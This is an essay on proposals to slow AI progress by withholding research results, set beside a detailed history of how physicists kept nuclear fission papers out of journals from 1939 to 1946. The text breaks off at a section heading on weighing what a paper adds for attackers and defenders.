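# Controlling the publication of AI research to slow dangerous progress: verification, priority records, restricted circulation and state review

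## The proposal and how AI results are published now

Publication control means withholding some research findings so that other people learn of them late, in part or never. Supporters of publication control in AI worry that open papers help all developers, including careless ones, build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. States and scientists have controlled publication in other fields, above all nuclear physics. AI researchers, by contrast, have for years mostly posted their papers, and often their code, for anyone to read.

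In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, complains that people who fear an AI catastrophe have dismissed slowing the technology down without giving it much thought. She lists possible ways to slow it down, from declining to work on AI to restricting the supply of computing power. The tenth is a change to scientific publishing. A journal would verify results and announce that they had been published, without giving any details. It would keep records of who found what first, release them later, and distribute funding to those who take part. Grace does not say who would run the journal, how long the papers would stay sealed or how large the payments should be. She tentatively guesses that someone should try measures of this kind, but claims no strong view.

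Grace models her proposal on the effort by Leo Szilárd and other physicists to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. According to her footnote on the case, authors sometimes sent papers to journals to establish their claim to a finding and asked the editors to delay printing indefinitely. Szilárd also suggested offering scientists funding in place of credit in the short term, and circulating the key papers to a limited group. Grace is not sure that anyone ever used the funding idea.

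### What a journal does

People who study scholarly publishing usually credit a journal with four functions. It registers a claim by recording the date the paper arrived, which settles priority, the recognition for making a discovery first. It certifies the work through peer review and distributes it to readers. It also archives the work, so that the text stays fixed and people can find it decades later. These functions don't have to happen at the same time. Under Grace's scheme, the journal still registers, certifies and archives the work, but tells readers only that a verified result exists.

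The functions do depend on one another, though. A few referees catch some errors, and readers who try to build on a result catch more. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how AI companies might handle dangerous information, lists the detection of mistakes and better reproducibility among the main benefits of open science. A sealed paper loses that second round of checking. Priority is also worth having largely because colleagues know what you did and cite it, and a dated record in a vault brings in no citations until somebody opens it, which is presumably why Grace adds the money.

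### What there is to withhold

Her proposal targets capabilities research, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Safety research is work whose main effect is to make them easier to understand, steer or contain, and slowing that down would defeat the purpose. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) draws a similar line inside one company, the developer of the Claude models. It puts under capabilities any research that aims to make AI systems generally better at tasks of any sort, and gives more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms as examples. The document also shows how the line blurs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models better behaved and also more valuable commercially, and Anthropic acknowledges a long-running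 debate over whether it "really" was safety research. (Anthropic thinks it was.)

A withheld result, in the sense of a finding that its authors or a reviewer keep out of open publication, can be one of several quite different things:

- An idea, such as the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which today's large language models rest. An idea may fit on a page, and nobody can take it back once it is out.
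- A training recipe: how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has, what data it learns from and how much, on what hardware and for how long.
- Code, the programs that carry the recipe out.
- Trained weights, the values of the parameters after training. Whoever holds the file can run the model, and modify it, without paying for the training again.
- A measured result, such as a test score or a law relating a model's size to its performance. Even with no method attached, it tells competitors that something works and is worth chasing.

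Measured results and ideas can matter as much as files. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, on how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data, may have increased the number of groups able to develop powerful language models. According to an analysis they cite, OpenAI's release of its GPT-3 model probably sped up imitation by generating publicity, revealing algorithmic insights and encouraging open-source tools. Both claims are tentative, and nobody can test what would have happened if OpenAI had withheld the GPT-3 paper in 2020.

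Companies already control weights by other means. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, which lets customers send queries to the developer's servers without ever holding the weights. A journal could add little to this control over weights, but it could plausibly seal ideas, recipes and measurements, along with the code that accompanies a paper.

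Developers also choose who sees a finding and when. As Wasil and colleagues point out, a developer can share a finding with the public, with screened applicants or with a few safety researchers, and can do it in stages, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 model in 2019. A developer that withholds a finding can still release it later, but it can't undo a release.

### How results come out

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. About 124,000 of the 2024 publications appeared in journals, and some 62,000 each in conference proceedings and in repositories, the websites where authors post preprints.

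Despite those figures, a journal is probably not the best place to control publication because, as Stanford HAI notes, AI papers often appear in a repository first and in a journal or conference later. These early versions, called preprints, are manuscripts that authors post online before, or instead of, peer review, usually after only light screening by the site. Prestige in machine learning also comes mostly from the big conferences, the largest of which, NeurIPS, drew about 26,000 people in 2025. By the time referees have finished with an AI paper, other researchers may have been reading it for months. The physicists of 1940 could achieve a good deal by getting a few editors to wait. A journal following Grace's plan would also need its authors to give up preprints, and it could not stop an author who preferred to post one.

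Companies also publish results without an outside referee. A developer launching a model typically releases a technical report or a system card, a document that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. The company decides what to include. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the data and the training method. OpenAI gave "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons, in a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote.

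### The companies close up

Publication norms in academic machine learning still favour sharing results openly and in detail. Norms at AI companies have become much less open since 2023, and some companies also restrict what their own staff may know.

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

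Google changed course in the same year for a different reason. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* cites a Washington Post report that Google researchers could release AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Google did this partly because it worried that its own papers had helped OpenAI make ChatGPT. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever instead gave a safety argument. He said that it makes no sense to open-source artificial general intelligence if it is going to be extremely potent, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share as much as it had.

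Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, reportedly tightened its publication rules again by 2025. The Financial Times broke the story that April. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, summarizes the changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from them. Other accounts of the same story give more detail. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never got permission at all. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company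 publishing the Transformer paper now.

These accounts all repeat a single newspaper investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. The investigation relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, which does not directly deny the findings.

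### Two motives for silence

Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy look the same from outside for a while, but they differ in what is withheld and when it is released. Under Google's 2023 rule, a paper can come out once the finding is in a product, so the delay doesn't depend on whether the finding has become safe to share. The reported blocks on papers about weaknesses in Gemini or OpenAI's models are worse for safety, because safety researchers often need to know how a system fails. A journal of the kind Grace has in mind would aim to publish many of those papers quickly, but would seal a new training method that the company may be happy to publish after six months.

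Still, when a company holds back results, its rivals learn of them later, whatever the motive. The ninth item on Grace's list is for AI companies to choose policies that slow other companies down, such as cutting back on helpful public research. Google seems to have done this without any interest in slowing AI as a whole.

Companies' statements about their motives also deserve some skepticism. Anthropic gives a safety reason, but it also sells Claude and benefits when competitors cannot copy its methods. OpenAI at least cited both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4.

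Companies also have a commercial reason to publish, because publishing attracts investors and researchers. Nolan reports that, according to Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The rules can't be the only cause, since the current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed pointed to rival pay offers, low morale and stock in companies about to go public. But if the rules did contribute, a scheme that gave scientists credit without disclosure might help their employers recruit and keep them.

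### How much is left to govern

A journal can only seal the findings it receives, so it can't seal those that companies already keep to themselves. There seem to be a lot of these from work on the most capable current models.

Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made the code fully open source for only 4. In 2020 the two groups were about equal.

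Another measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, describing and monitoring their models. Stanford HAI reports an average of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. This average can shift when the compilers change the companies or the questions, so the fall from 2024 to 2025 is weaker evidence than the spread of scores within 2025. That year IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Companies disclosed least about training data and the resources used to build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that the big developers get middling scores because they want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one.

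Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities on their own produced one. Yet companies accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, against 68.1% for academia. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. That drop overstates how far company scientists have withdrawn from publishing, because the count puts papers that companies write jointly with universities in a separate category. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, more than the six credited to all of industry. Citations also take years to build up, so the 2024 list may still change.

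None of these figures shows what share of frontier findings is still published, because only the companies know how many findings they make. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from early 2026, says in general terms that the companies now keep private some research they might once have shared, and that ideas spread more slowly between groups as a result.

The scheme would therefore mainly cover university research and whatever companies still choose to release. That is a large body of work, and some of it matters at the frontier because companies read academic papers too. It is also international. Authors in China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, and authors in the United States contributed to 46. To cover companies' private findings as well, the journal would have to persuade firms to show an outside referee work that they can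 already keep secret without the journal's help.

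## How fission papers were withheld, 1939 to 1946

Physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission away from Germany, and Grace's proposal borrows from both attempts. The first, in the spring of 1939, failed within weeks. The second began in 1940 and kept papers out of American journals until after the war. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs both from interviews and the participants' private papers. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth, differs on some points.

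The physics of fission explains what they wanted to hide. When a free neutron, one of the particles found in atomic nuclei, hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. This is fission. If each split also frees two or more neutrons, and enough of those split further nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction can run a power station, and a very fast one can make a bomb explode. At the start of 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons a fission released, so nobody knew whether a chain reaction was possible.

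### The patent and the plan of 1935

Szilárd had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, soon after he fled the Nazis for England and about five years before anyone discovered fission. In 1934 he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to declare the patent secret, warning that bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones might be possible.

Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Weart treats it as Szilárd's attempt to restrict the use of his work, by the only means then open to a scientist. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks that Szilárd wanted officials' attention and money, and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. As he told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, and military and technical officials then had to examine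 it closely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation for which Grace wrote a study of Szilárd, leaves the question open. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

Szilárd's next idea was much closer to what Grace proposes. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, suggesting that nuclear physicists agree to share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he was after money because he took out patents, and secrecy in science seemed alien to them. Szilárd had expected this reaction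 and wrote that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

### The scheme of March 1939

Szilárd was in New York when he learned of fission in January 1939. He told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that fission work should stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilárd recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

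On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he correctly believed was working on the same question. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might send a cable in a few weeks if the physicists in New York agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was studying fission and asked for help for a refugee colleague, but said nothing about secrecy. The French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they held back. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

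Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was then doing a similar experiment. By mid-March Fermi, Szilárd and their colleagues had also seen the neutrons, and estimated that each fission released about two (the true figure is about 2.5). They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

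Then they heard about the French note in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was what mattered. He also argued that Joliot would have to stop publishing too, since the Americans could read Joliot's results and he could not read theirs. This assumed that Joliot cared more about seeing the American results than about publishing his own first, which turned out to be wrong. Fermi was unconvinced and left the decision to George Pegram, a respected older physicist at Columbia, who took his time.

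Meanwhile Szilárd and his friends went ahead, and on 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a proposal. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, but editors would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Authors would also send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The use of journals to certify who had made a discovery first was new since 1935. Weisskopf did not say who would decide when the danger had passed.

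The group recruited quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promised their support, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States from Copenhagen, doubted that fission would make a bomb or that anyone could hide important results from military experts. He agreed to help anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute to check with him before publishing. Physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who had also been studying neutrons from uranium, promised to hold back future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too. He saw nearly all important American physics papers, so he could put any newcomer to the subject in touch with the group.

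The organizers therefore needed agreement from a few laboratories and perhaps three journals. By early April most had agreed, but the French had not. Agreement was also conditional. Eugene Wigner, also an organizer, wrote to a colleague in Britain that the Americans were willing to withhold papers but knew they might lose out if scientists elsewhere published.

### Why Joliot refused

The French cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group.

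This was a misunderstanding. Roberts had seen delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments emit seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Science Service's writer had noted that there might not be enough of them, but the headline was about an explosive chain reaction. On 16 March the agency made matters worse with a second release, which described the French discovery as comparable to Roberts's and a confirmation of it. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen this release. If so, they had reason to believe that the secret was out and that somebody else was getting credit for their work.

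Szilárd answered that Roberts's paper was harmless, that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate, and that the Columbia physicists were already delaying their own papers. He asked whether the French would do the same. Joliot replied on 7 April that he favored publishing now.

Joliot refused again after Szilárd had dealt with the news story, so the story can't have been his only reason. Weart lists others that the French team later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team could hardly believe that everyone would stick to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, its promoters were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and feared they would struggle to raise money for it if others published first. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate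 among four countries without German and Soviet physicists seeing them.

Smyth instead writes that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had published one letter, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart is more reliable on what Joliot told the Americans, because he prints the cables, which name Science Service. The two accounts may still concern the same experiment, since Roberts's group also published its work on delayed neutrons in the *Physical Review* that year.

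Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) are harsher in *Nuclear Fission*, their study of how people reacted to the discovery, describing Joliot's team as "disregarding Szilard's plea". That seems a bit unfair, because Szilárd had promised a cable and sent none for two months. Better organization might have helped. Weart suggests that the French would have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Pegram did not know how many people had already agreed to secrecy when he decided it was hopeless. The Columbia physicists then told the *Physical Review* to print. The letter by Szilárd and Walter Zinn came out in the issue of 15 April, two weeks later than the journal had first planned.

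### What the French paper set off

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

Officials in Germany and Britain heard about the French work within days. Badash and colleagues describe how Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which arranged a conference for 29 April, where the participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. On 24 April two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, separately wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and by the summer Army Ordnance had its own office for nuclear research. In Britain, G. P. Thomson of Imperial College alerted the government, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign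 Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The evidence for a Soviet reaction is weaker, and Weart says only that the French work may have played a role there.

MIRI goes further and says that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, though "research programmes" would be more accurate. The British programme nearly lapsed after war broke out. It revived only in spring 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, would be enough for a bomb.

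Silence in Paris might have gained some months, but it was unlikely to gain years. The general idea of an atomic bomb was already public. Newspapers wrote about it throughout the spring, and at the end of April Bohr discussed at a physics meeting in Washington whether an explosion could wreck New York. In June Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, published a review of fission research which concluded that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. But people had been speculating in print since February, and the German letters followed within days of the French measurement. A number from a good laboratory moved officials in a way that speculation had not. Without the French paper, German physicists would probably have had to measure the number themselves or wait for someone else to publish it.

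### Papers held back one at a time

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and American physicists went on publishing almost as before. President Roosevelt had set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilárd hoped that it would deal with secrecy, and he also asked it to consider paying young physicists who gave up publications. The only result he got at a meeting in late April 1940 was an admiral's suggestion that the uranium scientists might censor themselves.

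By then Szilárd had already begun delaying publication of his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a reactor made of uranium and carbon would behave. He concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work, and asked the journal to delay printing. The journal's publications office in New York kept the manuscript instead of sending it to the printer with special instructions, which would have complicated the printer's work. Tate accepted the paper in early April but wanted it shorter. In May Szilárd told him that Briggs had asked for a further delay, and that more papers of this kind would probably arrive and raise questions of principle.

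Szilárd also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student in Fermi's circle, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi and Anderson had just measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must not absorb too many neutrons, and carbon seemed to absorb very few. When Szilárd suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939, and Fermi kept the measurement secret at his request.

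In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a short paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Ordinary uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which is no use as a bomb material. Turner pointed out that in a reactor uranium-238 would absorb neutrons and change, in several steps, into a new element, later named plutonium, that ought to fission easily. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them far more easily than they can separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. He thought his idea too speculative to do any harm, but at Szilárd's urging he asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing it.

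Nobody had asked Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley to do the same. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed their letter reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, the first and most essential step in Turner's process. They had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Szilárd relied on personal contacts to withhold papers, so he could only stop the ones he heard about, and he heard about them from people who already suspected that their work was sensitive. Protesting a published paper was also risky, since anyone who heard the complaint would learn which paper to read.

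### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more regular way to withhold papers. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat on the physical sciences division of its National Research Council. At a division meeting, he argued for censoring fission papers, and despite some skepticism the council set up a committee.

The sources disagree on when he did this. Smyth writes that Breit made the proposal at the division's April 1940 meeting and that the committee was set up "a little later that spring". Weart places the breakthrough around the beginning of June. Both can be right if Breit made the proposal in April and began writing to editors in June. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, agreed to the plan as German troops were pursuing the last of the French army, which also suggests June. He added that he would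 have opposed it six months earlier. If so, the committee existed or was about to when McMillan and Abelson's letter appeared, but it was not yet screening papers.

A smaller disagreement is over who chaired the main committee. In a telephone interview, Breit remembered Frank Jewett as the chairman (Weart 1975, *Gregory Breit*, interview notes). Smyth names the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart and lists the other eight members. Smyth is probably right, since he was writing five years after the event and Breit was speaking after thirty-five.

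The council's Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its first subcommittee, which dealt with uranium and also included Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. In the interview, Breit recalled that he described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and that he left out Szilárd because some people were prejudiced against him. The physicists he consulted had no official clearance and were simply trusted.

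According to Smyth, an editor who doubted whether to publish a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to the whole subcommittee, collected the members' views and told the editor the outcome. Weart adds that the members circulated papers by mail, approved some as innocuous and withheld others. Breit planned to let a limited number of researchers see the sensitive ones.

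Breit also told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, in a book or in some other form, with the original date on each and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit. The French had worried about losing credit in 1939, and Breit's offer addressed that concern better than Weisskopf's cable had, though it gave no date for publication.

The arrangement was voluntary throughout, and no official had the power to stop a paper. Even so, Weart says that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, and Smyth congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. Smyth was writing an official history, though, and might have been reluctant to mention exceptions. The government played some part, since Briggs ran a federal bureau and the president's uranium committee, although Weart says it played none.

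Breit's procedure was an improvement, but the fall of France probably did more than anything in the design to make it work where the 1939 scheme had failed. Physicists who had thought secrecy improper now felt that they were more or less at war. Breit also needed only American editors to cooperate, because the French, British and German physicists had already stopped publishing on fission, and he spoke for the National Research Council, while Szilárd had spoken mostly for himself.

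His committee also had less and less to do. Smyth reports that the arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but that the flow of papers had almost stopped because so many physicists had joined war projects. Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from self-censorship by individuals, to censorship by journals, to civilian government secrecy and finally to military secrecy. The people who set up the early stages thought they were temporary.

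### The release of 1946

The withheld papers came out in 1946, after a slightly awkward exchange of letters. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reconstructs that exchange from the archives of the American Physical Society, which publishes the *Physical Review*.

On 5 March 1946 Tate wrote to Edward Condon, who was both the society's president and Briggs's successor at the Bureau of Standards. Tate was sending to press 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. He attached a list and invited Condon to stop publication if he thought it unwise. Condon answered three weeks later. He agreed that further delay would only hold up research, but he worried about "spy scare hysteria" and wanted to be able to show that they had checked. He suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down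 as head of the bomb project's declassification committee.

Tate wrote to Tolman on 29 March that the authors all favoured publishing and that, in his judgment, the letters revealed nothing Smyth had not already indicated in print. He added that, because of Condon's delay, it was probably a little late to stop them anyway. Tolman replied on 4 April that an article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. But an editor might still violate the Espionage Act, he wrote, so a prudent one would consult John Ruhoff, now in charge of declassification. Tolman guessed that most of the material would pass and that a few items might need cutting.

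Nobody knows whether Tate ever asked Ruhoff. Many of the papers appeared in the April 1946 issue, including two letters by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had received in January and March 1941. The discoverers do not seem to have lost credit because of the delay, since Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

Szilárd had less luck with his reactor paper. He sent Tate a shortened version in May 1946, but the journal's editors would print only the original text. In August he told Tate that the Army had asked him not to publish for the time being, for reasons he didn't understand. He had withheld the paper voluntarily, before the government was paying for any such work, but he could no longer decide for himself to release it.

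The release came eight months after the bombs had made the main facts public, and it depended on an editor's judgment and a few letters between colleagues. Three men could manage this for 18 items, but they could not handle even a very small share of today's AI papers.

### How closely Grace follows the physicists

Grace's footnote on the case is largely accurate. The Columbia group asked for an indefinite delay in March 1939, and Szilárd and Turner asked for delays in 1940. There is no sign that Briggs's committee took up the funding idea. Szilárd proposed limited circulation three times, counting Breit's version, which came partly from long conversations with Szilárd. It is less clear how widely the withheld papers circulated. Breit's reviewers saw them, but Weart describes the wider readership only as part of the plan.

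Her main proposal goes beyond anything the physicists tried because it includes a public announcement. Tate did accept Szilárd's paper before shelving it, so the journal had both judged the work and recorded its date. But he announced nothing, and Breit would not even name uranium in the title of his subcommittee. The physicists were hiding the existence of their results as well as the contents. Announcing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, even without a number, would have given away most of what mattered.

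### Did silence keep Germany off graphite?

The most impressive claim for the scheme is that it kept Fermi's carbon measurement from German physicists. Graphite, a dense form of carbon, was the moderator in the first working reactor, which Fermi built in Chicago in December 1942. German physicists gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, but they never had enough of it. Weart argues that they gave up on graphite because of a mistaken measurement, and that the course of the war might have changed if Fermi had published the correct value.

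Patrick Park, a researcher at Princeton, and two colleagues, Herzele and Koeth, dispute the story of the mistake in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They go back to the German wartime reports and recalculate the experiments. The quantity at issue is the absorption cross section, which measures how likely an atom is to capture a passing neutron. A lower value is better for a reactor. It is given here in millibarns, a very small unit of area.

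| Source of the figure | Absorption by pure carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, New York, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, Heidelberg, January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Repeat measurement, Chicago, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation by Park and colleagues | 3.15 |

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen packed Siemens graphite around a source of neutrons and measured the diffusion length $L$, a gauge of how far neutrons travel before the material captures them. They got about 36 cm. The absorption follows from

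$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume and $\sigma_s$ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. This gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite, impurities included. To find the share due to impurities, they burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for 1.7. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so even perfectly pure carbon looked marginal, and the graphite they actually had looked hopeless.

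They made two errors. First, they used 4 barns for the scattering value, where the modern figure is 4.93, and this alone inflated the result for their graphite from about 7.7 to 9.2. Fermi used nearly the same wrong value. Second, their graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Some of the boron escaped when they burned the graphite, so they attributed its neutron absorption to the carbon. A colleague had told Bothe that tests on such graphite found no boron.

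A published value of 3.0 could well have helped Bothe here, because it would have matched Heisenberg's prediction and suggested that something other than carbon in the bricks was absorbing neutrons. This is the best argument for Weart's claim. Park and colleagues think errors in Fermi's method made impure commercial graphite look almost pure, so his figure was partly luck, but a German reader would not have known that.

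The German programme found the boron anyway. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported about seven parts per million of it in Siemens graphite. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Army Ordnance distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, so German secrecy may have caused part of the effect credited to American secrecy. But the Army's own review of February 1942 acknowledged small boron impurities in the sample, and still rejected carbon because making it any purer was "practically impossible".

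Park and colleagues think this was a sound judgment. The Siemens graphite contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered. Heating graphite doesn't remove boron, and nobody developed a method that does until 1947. Making pure graphite therefore required a clean raw material, petroleum coke, and Siemens had lost its American imports of it in January 1940. Germany was also short of coke for making steel. The Americans solved the problem because a small firm in Pennsylvania found unusually pure coke nearby, and because the government then gave graphite the highest priority in war production. Even so, in May 1942 Fermi's test pile was still just short of what a chain reaction needs.

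Park and colleagues are not professional historians, but they build on the work of one, Mark Walker, who had already shown that Heisenberg's account should not be accepted uncritically. Heisenberg was the main source for the tale of Bothe's blunder. Just after the war he was vague about why the Germans had ruled out graphite, but by 1967 he was blaming Bothe's experiment outright, saying there had been air gaps between the bricks. Park and colleagues find that these gaps had a negligible effect.

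They are more convincing about 1942 than about 1941. If German physicists had read in the summer of 1940 that carbon worked as a moderator, they might have started looking for purer graphite a year or more earlier, when resources were less stretched. They might have found some, but they would have needed hundreds of tons, made from coke that Germany mostly didn't have, so withholding the result probably made little difference to the outcome.

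Withholding Anderson and Fermi's figure also hurt the Allies. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in 1940, already committed to heavy water, and Weart says the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. He thinks the figure could have led them in a different direction too. Under the March 1939 plan, British laboratories were supposed to receive the manuscripts.

MIRI reports that Grace's own study, which nobody had separately vetted, reached a similarly modest conclusion. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilárd could not have known in 1940 that Germany would run short of coke, and keeping one number out of a journal was a precaution that took little effort.

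## Deciding which results to withhold

Gregory Breit's subcommittee screened papers on one subject, and its members knew the physics well. A journal like the one Grace proposes would receive papers from all of AI, most of them harmless, and its reviewers would need a way to identify the harmful ones.

Publication helps people who are trying to prevent harm as well as those who would cause it, so withholding everything that somebody might misuse would be far too broad. A reviewer has to compare what a paper adds for each group. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call the two groups attackers and defenders and break the comparison into parts.

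### What a paper adds for each side

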